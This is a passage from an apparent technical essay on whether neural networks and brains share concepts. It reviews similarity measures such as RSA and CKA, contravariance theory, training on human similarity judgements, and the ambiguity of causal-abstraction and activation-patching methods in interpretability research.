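In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe study networks with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity. An input x produces the hidden activation vector W₁x and the output W₂W₁x. If Q is any invertible matrix, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ doesn't change the output, because the second layer cancels Q, as with the invertible maps discussed earlier.

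It usually does change the similarity matrix. If X has one column per item, the table of dot products between activation vectors changes like this:

XᵀW₁ᵀW₁X → XᵀW₁ᵀ(QᵀQ)W₁X

QᵀQ is the identity matrix only if Q is orthogonal, so a non-orthogonal Q generally changes the geometry. For example, Q = diag(0.1, 10) turns network A's activation vector (10a, b) into network C's (a, 10b).

Braun, Grant and Saxe showed how much freedom this leaves, using a task in which a network must place items in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve the task perfectly while the items' activation vectors form the shape of an elephant. The resulting similarity matrix has a lot of structure, but none of it comes from the hierarchy.

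They divide the solutions to such a task into four classes by what each keeps as small as possible, measuring size as the sum of the squared entries.

| Class of solution | What it minimises, besides the training error | Is its similarity matrix unique? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | No |
| Least-squares | The overall map, W₂W₁ | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | The hidden activations, W₁X, plus the output weights, W₂ | Yes |
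| Minimum weight-norm | Both sets of weights, W₁ and W₂ | Yes |

General linear and least-squares solutions can carry information through the hidden layer that the task doesn't need, as long as the output weights ignore or cancel it. The activation vectors of the two minimum-norm classes can't carry this extra information and are fixed except for a rotation or reflection. The two classes still have different similarity matrices. On the hierarchy task, the minimum representation-norm matrix reflects the hierarchy, while the minimum weight-norm matrix also reflects similarities among the inputs.

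In simulations, Braun, Grant and Saxe moved networks at random among the weights that solve a task and computed RSA scores between them. Scores that involved a least-squares solution fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores between minimum-norm solutions stayed constant, although a minimum representation-norm network and a minimum weight-norm network didn't match perfectly even when they computed the same function. They also used linear regression, a common way to compare models with brains, to predict one network's activations from another's. How well this worked depended mainly on the networks' solution classes, and much less on whether they computed the same function.

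Even a unique similarity matrix doesn't fully determine the function. When the inputs are linearly independent, the similarity matrix of the minimum representation-norm solution is the square root of the matrix of dot products between the correct outputs. Suppose one network learns to answer "cat" for cats and "dog" for dogs, and another learns the reverse. Swapping two output units doesn't change any dot product between outputs, so the two networks have the same hidden geometry. Both group the animals in the same way, but the variable that separates cats from dogs has opposite effects on their answers.

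### What noise selects

Noise in the weights can push a network towards a unique geometry, while noise in the inputs can't. We can see why in a network with one hidden unit that has to return its input, so that w₂w₁ = 1. If we add noise e to the input, the output is x + e whatever the individual weights are. If we add independent noise e₁ and e₂ to the two weights instead, the error is:

(w₂ + e₂)(w₁ + e₁)x − x = (w₂e₁ + w₁e₂ + e₁e₂)x

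When x is 1 or −1 and the noise in the weights has variance s², the expected squared error is s²(w₁² + w₂²) + s⁴. With s = 0.1, this is about 0.02 if both weights are 1, but about 1 if w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1. So a network that has to tolerate noisy weights is limited in how large or small it can make its representation of the input.

Weight noise also penalises irrelevant activity. Network C has a hidden unit with the value 10b, which doesn't affect the output because its output weight is zero. If noise moves that weight to 0.1, the unit adds 10b × 0.1 = b to the output, which is as large as the correct answer. The version of C that best tolerates this noise doesn't represent b. If we chose versions of A, B and C for their tolerance of noisy weights, A and C would both represent only a, and B would represent only b, so two of the networks would have the same geometry exactly when they compute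 the same function.

Braun, Grant and Saxe prove that, in general, only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the expected error under weight noise. Under input noise, every least-squares solution does equally well, so the hidden geometry remains almost arbitrary. It also remains almost arbitrary if we choose the solutions that do best on a second, unseen dataset. Input noise and new data affect the output only through the overall map W₂W₁, which Q doesn't change. Two networks that generalise well could therefore have very different geometries.

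The researchers checked these conclusions in nonlinear networks with 1,024 hidden rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative values with zero. They trained the networks to read handwritten digits, starting from small weights. In one network, they reshaped the activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the label the network gave to any training image.

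They also altered trained networks in four ways that don't affect what the network computes:

- multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number
- duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies
- adding a unit whose outgoing weights are zero
- changing how the network would respond to input patterns that never occur in the training images.

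Rescaling, duplicating and adding units made the networks more sensitive to weight noise, though duplication did the least harm because the noise in the copies partly averages out. Changing how the networks responded to unseen patterns made them more sensitive only to input noise. When there was almost no noise, none of the alterations affected accuracy on test images.

Ordinary training may favour solutions with small weights even when the training objective doesn't require them, which could explain why trained networks often have geometries that reflect their tasks. Braun, Grant and Saxe treat this as a bias that a researcher would need to demonstrate for a given network. Some evidence suggests that the bias is incomplete. In a minimum representation-norm solution, two unrelated outputs that vary equally account for equal shares of the variance in the hidden layer. In the experiments with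 easy and hard features, the network had to output two features that met these conditions, but the easy one accounted for about ten times as much of the variance as the hard one.

### Bends that a linear map can't remove

Nonlinear units remove some of the freedom that Q gives a linear network. Yamins and Nayebi build a theory on this in *Contravariance Theory*. The name comes from a principle Rosa Cao and Yamins proposed in 2024, that the harder a task is, the fewer ways there are for a network of a given size to solve it. Two networks that solve a hard task are therefore more likely to resemble each other.

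The theory compares two networks, F and G, using the values in each layer before the nonlinearity. If z_F(x) and z_G(x) are these values for an input x, the layers are weakly aligned when a linear map T and a constant shift c turn one into the other without losing information:

z_G(x) = T z_F(x) + c, for every input x in the task

They are strongly aligned when the individual units match. Each unit j in F then has its own partner π(j) in G, with the same value up to a constant factor:

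z_G,π(j)(x) = αⱼ z_F,j(x)

A ReLU unit, or "axis", is used if its pre-activation is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. A unit whose pre-activation is always positive passes it on unchanged and could be merged into the linear part of the network, while one whose pre-activation is always negative always outputs zero.

Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, then every used unit in the earlier layer has a partner. Let m(ε) be the smallest number of used units that this layer needs for any network of the same design to solve the task with an error of at most ε. If the layer in F has d units, then:

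share of F's units with a partner in G ≥ m(ε)/d

For example, if a layer has 80 units and the task requires using at least 60 of them, at least 75% of the units must match. The number m(ε) is their measure of how hard the task is.

The proof relies on the bend that a used ReLU unit produces where its value crosses zero. Suppose a layer of F has two units with values z₁ and z₂, and the same layer of G has the values (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. The layers are weakly aligned because one is a rotation (with a reflection) of the other. Hold z₂ at 1 and raise z₁ from −0.5 to 0.5. The output of F's first unit bends at z₁ = 0, where it starts to rise from zero. G's first value stays positive and its second stays negative, so after the ReLU one rises in a straight line and the other stays at zero. No weighted sum of these can have a bend. If F's next layer uses F's first unit, the two networks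 can't be weakly aligned at that next layer. They can be weakly aligned at both layers only if their bends occur in the same places, which forces the used units to match.

Rotating a layer before its nonlinearity can therefore change the function the network computes, unlike a rotation that a following linear layer can undo. The result also brings the two tests of a shared concept closer together, because matched units have much the same causes and effects. They depend on the input in the same way, up to a constant factor, and produce corresponding bends in the next layer.

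So far this assumes that the networks are already weakly aligned at two adjacent layers. Imran Thobani and colleagues had found a pattern like this in image networks trained from different starting weights. The networks were close to weakly aligned before each nonlinearity, moved apart after it, and came back together at the next layer, like the teeth of a zip. Yamins and Nayebi's "zippering" theorem gives a reason. Suppose F and G are weakly aligned at a late layer s, and the layers from q to s − 1 are minimal, which roughly means that no unit duplicates work that the others could do. Then, except for a set of weights so small that randomly chosen weights would never fall in it:

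weak alignment at layer s ⇒ strong alignment at layers q, …, s − 1

The values at layer s are weighted sums of the outputs of the units at layer s − 1. In a minimal network there is almost always only one way to write these sums, so the units at layer s − 1 must match. The same argument then applies to each earlier layer.

Real networks never match exactly, so there is also an approximate version. If e is the mismatch at layer s, the share of units at layer r that match to an accuracy of θ is at least:

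1 − e² · L² / ((1 − θ)² · d)

Here d is the number of units at layer r, and L is the largest factor by which a mismatch can grow on the way back from layer s to layer r. Suppose layer r has 1,000 units, L is 8 and we want an accuracy of 0.9. If the final mismatch is 0.1, the bound guarantees that about 94% of the units match, but if it is 0.5, the bound guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated the constants for real networks, so we don't yet know how much the bound guarantees in practice.

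We also don't know whether trained networks are close to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that many use a large share of their units, because language models keep improving as they get larger, and they propose checking this by pruning units or retraining narrower networks. We don't know whether training tends to produce the rare weights for which the theorem fails, either. The requirement that the final layers match is also demanding, since two networks can give every image the same label while having quite different output scores. The elephant network, for example, kept its labels while its scores changed. I think the theory shows convincingly that a hard task can force networks to share their internal variables, but it doesn't yet let us conclude that two particular networks do.

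### Extra copies of a unit

RSA and CKA can be misleading even when these assumptions about shared axes hold, because they depend on how many copies of each unit a network has. Suppose one network has 100 units with the value a and one unit with the value b, while another has one unit with the value a and 100 with the value b. The next layer in each network divides the weight among the copies, so the outputs are identical. In the first network, the dot product between two items with values (a, b) and (a′, b′) is 100aa′ + bb′, the same as in network A, whose activation vector is (10a, b). The second network has the same dot products as network C, so the linear CKA between the two networks is only 0.02.

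Extra copies are one source of the task-irrelevant geometry that can hide the core geometry two networks share. Yamins and Nayebi give several ways to remove this irrelevant geometry, after which RSA and CKA obey the same kind of theorem as linear maps. In neuroscience, uneven sampling can have the same effect as extra copies. If an electrode records many neurons of one kind, those neurons will dominate the similarity matrix even if the brain relies equally on another kind.

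The theory predicts that, among networks that perform well, linear regression with a penalty on large weights should be better than raw RSA or CKA at predicting behaviour. A 2024 study by Yiqing Bo and colleagues found the opposite, but many of its networks had random weights and performed poorly, so the theory doesn't apply to them. Nobody seems to have tested the prediction on suitable networks.

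The theory applies less directly to transformers. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to a running vector called the residual stream. Yamins and Nayebi show that matched axes can emerge inside the components that compute those results, but the coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, so two transformers might share variables that a unit-by-unit comparison of their residual streams would miss.

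### Training on people's similarity judgements

If human-like geometry brings human-like function, networks with that geometry should learn and generalise more as people do. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) compared 491 vision models and found a U-shaped relation, in which the models most like people and those least like people learned better from a few examples than those in between. The most human-like models also coped better with naturally misleading images and with changes in the kind of image. They concluded that similarity to people is often sufficient for these abilities, but not necessary. The study compared existing models, so differences in geometry may not have caused the differences in performance.

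A more direct approach is to change the geometry and keep everything else the same. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues used 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people who each saw three pictures at a time and chose the odd one out. They left the vision models unchanged and fitted a linear map to the models' final activation vectors so that the two most similar vectors in each trio would usually belong to the two pictures that people had kept together.

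They fitted this map in several ways. A "naive" version was free to rearrange the space in any way that matched people's choices. Another, which they called gLocal, also had to preserve which images were close neighbours in the original space. For one large CLIP model, which had learned from captioned images, the results were:

| | Original | Naive map | gLocal map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people's odd-one-out choices | 47.5% | 60.5% | 60.4% |
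| Accuracy after learning from five examples per class | 71.1% | 50.7% | 72.3% |
| Anomaly detection | 94.8% | 93.1% | 96.7% |

Guessing would give 33% agreement with people. The anomaly detection score is the chance that the method rates an image from an unfamiliar class as stranger than one from the familiar class.

The naive and gLocal maps match people's similarity judgements almost equally well, but the naive map cuts accuracy by 20 points while the gLocal map raises it slightly. The judgements are mostly about broad categories, such as animals and food, so matching them well doesn't determine the finer arrangement. In a similar CLIP model, only 12.2% of images kept their nearest neighbour after the naive map, compared with 76.3% after the gLocal map. Muttenthaler and colleagues could not have predicted which map would be useful from a score based on human odd-one-out choices.

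The gains from the gLocal map were larger when the test required broad categories. In one test, the method had to recognise new members of a category after seeing only certain kinds, such as some mammals but not others. One model's anomaly detection score rose from 73.7% to 87.1%. Models trained only on ImageNet didn't improve consistently, perhaps because they hadn't learned the distinctions people use. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted the map to choices that deliberately differed from people's, it either had no effect or made performance substantially worse, so the gains probably depend on the content of the human judgements.

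We can explain these gains without assuming that the model has acquired a new concept. Suppose a network represents kind (1 for an animal, −1 for a vehicle) and colour (5 for red, −5 for blue). A user shows it one red animal, at (1, 5), and one blue vehicle, at (−1, −5), then asks about a blue animal, at (1, −5). The blue animal is 2 units from the vehicle and 10 from the other animal, so a method that copies the nearest example's label will call it a vehicle. If a linear map makes kind five times as large and colour five times as small, the distances swap and the method correctly calls it an animal. The map added no information about kind, but it made that information easier for a new classifier to use. This fits Harvey and colleagues' result that similarity scores measure how well the same linear readouts work in two systems.

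This must be roughly what happened in the 2023 experiments, because the network itself never changed. The linear map came after its last layer, and a new classifier or a nearest-neighbour rule used the result. The network's internal variables therefore kept whatever causal roles they had before the experiment.

*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes a later study, led by Muttenthaler and published in *Nature*, that did change the networks. The human judgements covered too few images to retrain a large model without making it forget other things, so the researchers trained a small adapter on top of a fixed model. They used this "teacher" to make millions of human-like odd-one-out choices about a million images, then trained other models on those choices.

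Before this training, many vision models made odd-one-out choices that people found strange. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people choose the starfish, but most of the models chose the cat, apparently because they relied on background colour and texture. The retrained models agreed with people much more often, including on a new set of judgements, and were less certain about the choices that took people longer. In their activation spaces, the representations of two dogs moved closer together, and those of an owl and a truck moved further apart. Lampinen and Greff report that the models also became better at learning a category from a single image and at handling changes in the kind of image.

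This is stronger evidence of a functional change than the 2023 result, because training altered the layers that process the images. A network that relied on background texture would probably fail to arrange new images as people do. But the retrained network might still pass all of these tests by separating animals from plants using some other property that correlates with being an animal.

Human judgements are also an imperfect target. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) trains video models on people's odd-one-out choices about short clips of social situations and tests them on 50 clips left out of training. People's choices are so noisy that the estimated ceiling for how well a model can match them is an R² of 0.213. Even a model that reached this ceiling could leave much about how people perceive the clips undetermined.

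### Human-like geometry from other kinds of training

Networks can also acquire human-like geometry without being trained on similarity. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, networks that learned only very broad distinctions between images matched people's similarity judgements better than all the pretrained models in the comparison, many of which had learned from far more data. The match can't show that these networks learned their categories from the same evidence as people, or for the same purposes.

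Language models show a similar effect. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 models which of two things was more like a third, and built a similarity geometry from each model's answers. Models trained to follow instructions matched people better than models without this training, while the number of parameters mattered little. Since the geometry came from answers, part of the difference might arise because the training helps models understand the question, without changing how they arrange concepts internally.

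Robustness doesn't guarantee human-like categories either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tests four models that resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. The researchers made 1,008 images on which two of the models confidently chose different categories, and asked 60 people to judge them. People largely agreed with one another, but none of the four models matched their judgements significantly more often than chance. Because two models disagreed on each image, the models couldn't all have done well, but one with human-like categories could have done better than the others, and none did. These models may not have learned from human similarity judgements. Still, the result is a reason not to treat greater robustness in models that did learn from them as proof that those models categorise as people do.

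### Optimising the score itself

A similarity score can also rise without any improvement in function. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) showed this without using a network in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*. They started with a table of random numbers the same size as a set of recordings from a monkey's brain, then adjusted the numbers by gradient descent until the similarity score between the table and the recordings was close to its maximum. As the score rose, they checked how well a linear probe could recover information about the monkey's task from the table.

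In one experiment, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to respond to either the colour or the motion, depending on a cue. The artificial data could reach a CKA close to 1 with the real recordings even when a probe recovered the cue less accurately from the artificial data. Ordinary linear regression had the same problem.

The score at which the artificial data contained most of the information varied with the measure and the recordings. For one set of recordings, it ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across measures. For Procrustes similarity, a score above 0.5 might be good for one set of recordings, while another required more than 0.8.

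CKA was especially lenient because it depends so heavily on the directions in which the recordings vary most. Cloos and colleagues worked out what happens if we replace the activity along one direction, k, with noise of the same variance. If λᵢ is the variance along direction i, the scores between the original and altered data are approximately:

CKA ≈ (Σλᵢ² without λₖ²) / Σλᵢ²

NBS ≈ (Σλᵢ without λₖ) / Σλᵢ

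Normalised Bures similarity (NBS) is the cosine of the angle that one version of Procrustes distance measures. Suppose the recordings vary along only two directions, with 90% of the variance along the first and 10% along the second, and the animal's decision depends entirely on the second. If we replace the signal along the second direction with noise, all the information that matters to the decision is lost, but CKA is still 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. NBS falls to 0.9, and the Procrustes score that Cloos and colleagues use, which converts the angle to a scale from 0 to 1, falls to about 0.71.

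They also optimised pairs of scores together to see which combinations were possible. In the recordings they used for this test, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse. Yamins and Nayebi prove that a nearly perfect CKA does guarantee a good fit by rotation and scaling. In the two-direction example, a CKA of 0.99 still allowed the loss of a whole variable, so CKA may need to be even closer to 1 than that.

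The artificial data are a table of numbers with no later layers and no behaviour, so nothing in them can have a causal role, however closely their geometry matches the monkey's. The vision models trained on human judgements are more interesting, because they have to compute their geometry from images and can apply it to images they haven't seen. Their gains show that the new arrangement is useful for learning categories. But the tests measured accuracy and agreement with people without changing any of the variables behind that arrangement, so they don't show that those variables have the same causes and effects as the corresponding variables in people.

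This should be testable with interventions. Suppose people see a sea anemone and take it for a plant. A researcher could tell them it is an animal and record which of their other judgements change, such as whether it eats, whether it can feel pain, and whether it belongs with a fern or a fish. In a retrained vision model that treats the anemone as a plant, the researcher could take the part of the activation vector that seems to distinguish animals from plants and set it to its value for a fish. The model can't answer every question a person can, but if that part has the same causal role, the model's similarity choices and category labels should change in the same way as people's.

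## Whether sameness of causal role is well defined

Interventions can distinguish networks A and B, which have identical activation vectors but use different parts of them. But to intervene on a variable, a researcher needs an alignment map that identifies the variable in the network's activations, and the causal-role test doesn't specify which maps are allowed. If every map is allowed, almost any network passes the test for implementing almost any algorithm.

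### Any network, any algorithm

Most researchers use rotations or other linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, provided that:

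- we could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we can with sentences or digital images
- different inputs produce different activation vectors at every layer
- at every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that leads to it
- the network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer
- the network gives the right answer to every input.

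Most of these conditions are easy to meet. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second, if we ignore rounding.

A network that adds three digits, x + y + z, illustrates how the proof works. Suppose it computes y + z first, and we want to show, wrongly, that it computes x + y first. Our map gives each input a code number by writing its digits side by side, and puts the whole code into every coordinate, so the activation vector for 1, 2, 3 becomes (123, 123). We then declare that the first coordinate holds x + y, which is true in the sense that anyone who knows the code can work out the sum.

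We replace the first input's first coordinate with the second input's, which gives (456, 123). No input produces this pair, so we can choose which activation vector the map turns it back into. The algorithm predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so we choose a vector for which the network outputs 12, and we do the same for every other pair of inputs. We never run out of unused vectors, because each output has uncountably many. Every swap then gives the predicted answer, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1, even though the map did the addition.

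The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They compared single neurons, rotations, and reversible neural networks as maps on the matching game. With rotations, IIA for the obvious algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which seems to show where the network stores its variables. But with reversible networks as maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even when the network being analyzed had random weights.

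The exception was the rival algorithm that stores only the first object's identity, which stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small to learn the right map, because further tests suggested that the activations do contain the object's identity.

They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the sentences about John and Mary, a task known as indirect object identification. Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the person giving the object was named first or second. Only the two largest models (160 million and 410 million) had learned the task, but with random weights, models of every size reached an IIA of 100%. An untrained model has not learned to track who gave what to whom, so the structure must have come from the map. This result goes further than the theorem,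 which assumes that the network can already do the task.

The maps did not need to be as complicated later in training. The largest model started to get the task right around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly from the beginning, while one- and two-layer maps reached a perfect fit only as training went on. Rotations came close only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy. So the simplest map that works seems to be informative about the model even when the best available score isn't.

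Sutter and colleagues can't formally justify the conclusion that the model stores this variable linearly, though they find it tempting. They call the problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that a network uses, but if we allow more complicated ones, we have no principled way to weigh their complexity against gains in accuracy.

### Many explanations of one small network

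There are other sources of trouble besides complicated maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was on.

They first looked for circuits, meaning subsets of units and connections that give every right answer by themselves, and found 85. They then tried to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate whose value follows from the gates before it. On average, a circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations. One reason there are so many is that we can often divide a unit's activations in several places. For example, a unit that adds the two inputs has the value 0, 1 or 2. It means "at least one is on" if we divide its values between 0 and 1, and "both are on" if we divide them between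 1 and 2. The rest of the circuit rules out some of these interpretations but usually leaves many.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for groups of units with an IIA of 1. They tried two algorithms, and both fitted the network perfectly, with 159 different mappings in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, which fits the idea that harder tasks constrain a network more.

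No one can run this search on a large language model, and the problem may be less severe there. But it persisted in a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

This makes it too easy to conclude that two networks share a concept. If hundreds of algorithms fit each network, at least one will probably fit both, and a researcher who happens to test that one will report a shared variable. Another researcher could choose a different algorithm for each network and report that the networks work differently.

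We may not always need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different things but make the same predictions. If we only want to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets us do so may be good enough. Someone who wants to know which variables the network has needs more than that, and choosing the simplest explanation is a weak solution because one extra unit is a poor reason to reject an entirely different account.

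A stricter definition can remove some of the ambiguity. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that an algorithm can agree exactly with a network under interventions, but that this agreement doesn't establish where the network represents each variable. A *constructive* abstraction also assigns each variable its own separate block of the network. But the searches by Méloux and colleagues already assigned variables to particular units and still found many answers.

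### Waking a dormant pathway

Even a swap along a single straight direction can find a variable that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a network that returns its input unchanged. For an input x, the network's three hidden units have the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third.

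The third unit carries the signal. The first also varies with x but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping the third unit changes the activation vector to (1, 0, 5) and gives the correct output, 5. Swapping the coordinate along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a direction halfway between the first two units, changes the vector to (3, 2, 1) instead. The output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. This second swap leaves the third unit, which carries the signal, unchanged. It takes the difference between the inputs from the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, and uses it to activate the dormant second unit.

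Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using the task about John and Mary. They ran distributed alignment search (DAS) on the residual stream and in a feed-forward layer that, according to earlier work, contributes little to the task. A feed-forward layer computes the values of many units, then multiplies them by a matrix to write its result into the residual stream. The matrix maps at least three quarters of the possible directions to zero. They measured what percentage of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

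| What they swapped | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that the next step reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three swaps had similar effects. In the feed-forward layer, removing the part of the direction that nothing reads eliminated most of the effect, and swapping the whole layer slightly helped the model get the right answer. It was even possible to find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. A researcher who relied on the 46.7% would wrongly conclude that this layer normally supplies the variable.

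Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to both the evidence and the word "illusion". The direction in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The 46.7% figure measures confidence, and by that measure a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as an effect of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that confidence matters because several parts of the model contribute to the same signal, and three of them with an effect this large would together change the answer.

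Makelov and colleagues also found directions that seemed to change the model's knowledge of a fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. They fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that this tests the empty hypothesis that the model returns whatever answer the source had, and that the direction probably wouldn't work for any other fact. I think this criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the experiment with names, where Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence patterns.

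Wu and colleagues' third objection is that the test for an illusion can reject a good direction. In the network with three units, if we remove the part of the third unit's direction that doesn't affect the output and patch with what is left, only 20% of the effect remains, and the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation leaves 40% of the effect of the supposedly illusory direction, so the test wrongly ranks the third unit's direction below it. If we first rescale what is left to unit length, both directions keep their whole effect, and the test can't separate them.

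Makelov and colleagues themselves mention a good reason for this failure. We can describe the same hidden layer using three new perpendicular axes, (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 2)/√6 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3. The network's activation along the first is x/√2, and the output multiplies it by √2, so this axis now carries the signal. The output ignores the second axis, and the activation along the third is always 0. In this description, the "illusory" direction is the genuine one, and the original third unit is a mixture of a direction the output ignores and a dormant one.

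When a layer is considered alone, neither direction is more genuine than the other. Makelov and colleagues argue that real transformers are different, because a similar change of axes would have to mix the feed-forward layer with the residual stream, which are separate components. If they are right, we need to know how a signal travels through a network before we can interpret a successful swap.

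The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both found a good direction in the residual stream, which changed the answer in about 70 to 75% of swaps. Wu and colleagues see the other directions as facts about the geometry of representations worth discovering. That seems reasonable if the aim is to control a model. But a concept that two networks share should be one they use on ordinary inputs, and the feed-forward direction seems to have most of its effect only when an experimenter intervenes.

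### Activations that never occur naturally

The vector (3, 2, 1) never occurs in the three-unit network without an intervention. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily swaps produce such vectors. Suppose the activation vectors for one category fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, which includes (1, 0) and (0, 1). If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that enough swaps will produce a vector outside every shape except a box with its sides parallel to the axes.

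In measurements on real models, three common kinds of intervention, including a version of DAS, each produced activations that differed more from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations differed from each other. Some published experiments make much larger changes, multiplying a feature's value by as much as 15.

Leaving the natural range is sometimes harmless. If the later layers respond only to whether a value is positive, setting it to 5 instead of 2 makes no difference. It is a problem when the altered vector activates an otherwise inactive pathway, because the output may then confirm the hypothesis for the wrong reason. A swap may also change the model's behaviour in ways the experiment doesn't measure. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure from the natural range matters depends on the claim. A change that cancels out before the final output can undermine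 a claim about the intermediate layers but not one about the output.

A partial remedy is to train the alignment map to keep altered activations close to recorded ones, much as CLMAS does for a network that the experimenter can't alter. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this reduced the divergence without making the swaps less accurate.

The proof by Sutter and colleagues also relies on activation vectors that no input produces, but a rule that only requires activations to be close to natural ones would not block it. In the adding example, the map needs an unused vector for which the network outputs 12. The network's natural vector for 4, 5, 3 gives 12, and vectors extremely close to it usually will too, so the map can use one of those. The map would still be doing the addition, but with activations that look normal.

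### Attempts to narrow the choice

The most common response is to allow only linear maps, or only rotations. This prevents the map from doing arbitrary calculations, and the Pythia results suggest that rotations follow what a model has learned better than complicated maps do. There is also some evidence that linear maps are enough, since Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable, as of August 2025, that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. But they cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear way, so the restriction would miss some variables.

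It also allows some spurious ones. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes directions that imitate the variable a researcher is looking for by linking causally unrelated features. In one of its tasks, a linear map could make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps that combined a rotation with a further linear step were more prone to this than rotations alone, but rotations failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map.

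Another option is to penalise complexity, so that a complicated map is preferred only if it scores much better. Researchers tried this with probes, for instance by checking how well a probe could learn arbitrary labels, but they never agreed on how to set the penalty. The algorithm's complexity matters too. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that an algorithm with no internal variables is trivially faithful to a network, because it specifies nothing about what happens inside. An algorithm with more variables can be wrong in more ways, so a lower IIA for a detailed algorithm may be more informative than a perfect IIA for a vague one.

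The value of testing on new data depends on what is new. Sutter and colleagues got their 100% on swaps that they had not used in training, but when they trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. The map had apparently learned how to handle particular names, which testing on new sentences about the same people didn't reveal. A test with new names at least leaves fewer ways for the map to score well without finding a variable that belongs to the model. Directions that keep working across different names, sentence patterns and tasks are better candidates for such a variable.

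Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers should state what they are trying to measure, which interventions they will use, and which explanations those interventions can't tell apart. They call a set of explanations that the evidence can't separate an equivalence class. They compare this to having two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them.

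In this approach, researchers accept that the evidence may never single out one explanation and ask whether the remaining ambiguity matters for their task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that sorting a model's states into two groups requires knowing its variables only up to a linear map and a shift. To steer a model, it may be enough to find the right block of dimensions, even if we can't separate the variables inside it. To edit one piece of knowledge without changing the rest, we need to identify the individual variable.

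Joshi and colleagues also reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could take about half to mean more than the evidence supported. For example, swapping a component may show that it is sufficient to change a behaviour, but a paper may call it "the" mechanism, which suggests that nothing else could change that behaviour. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary more than the findings.

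Stating the permitted maps in advance would stop researchers from trying more and more flexible ones until one fits. Two researchers who reach different verdicts could also check whether they disagree because they allowed different maps. They would still need some other basis for deciding which maps to allow.

### What the restriction assumes about geometry

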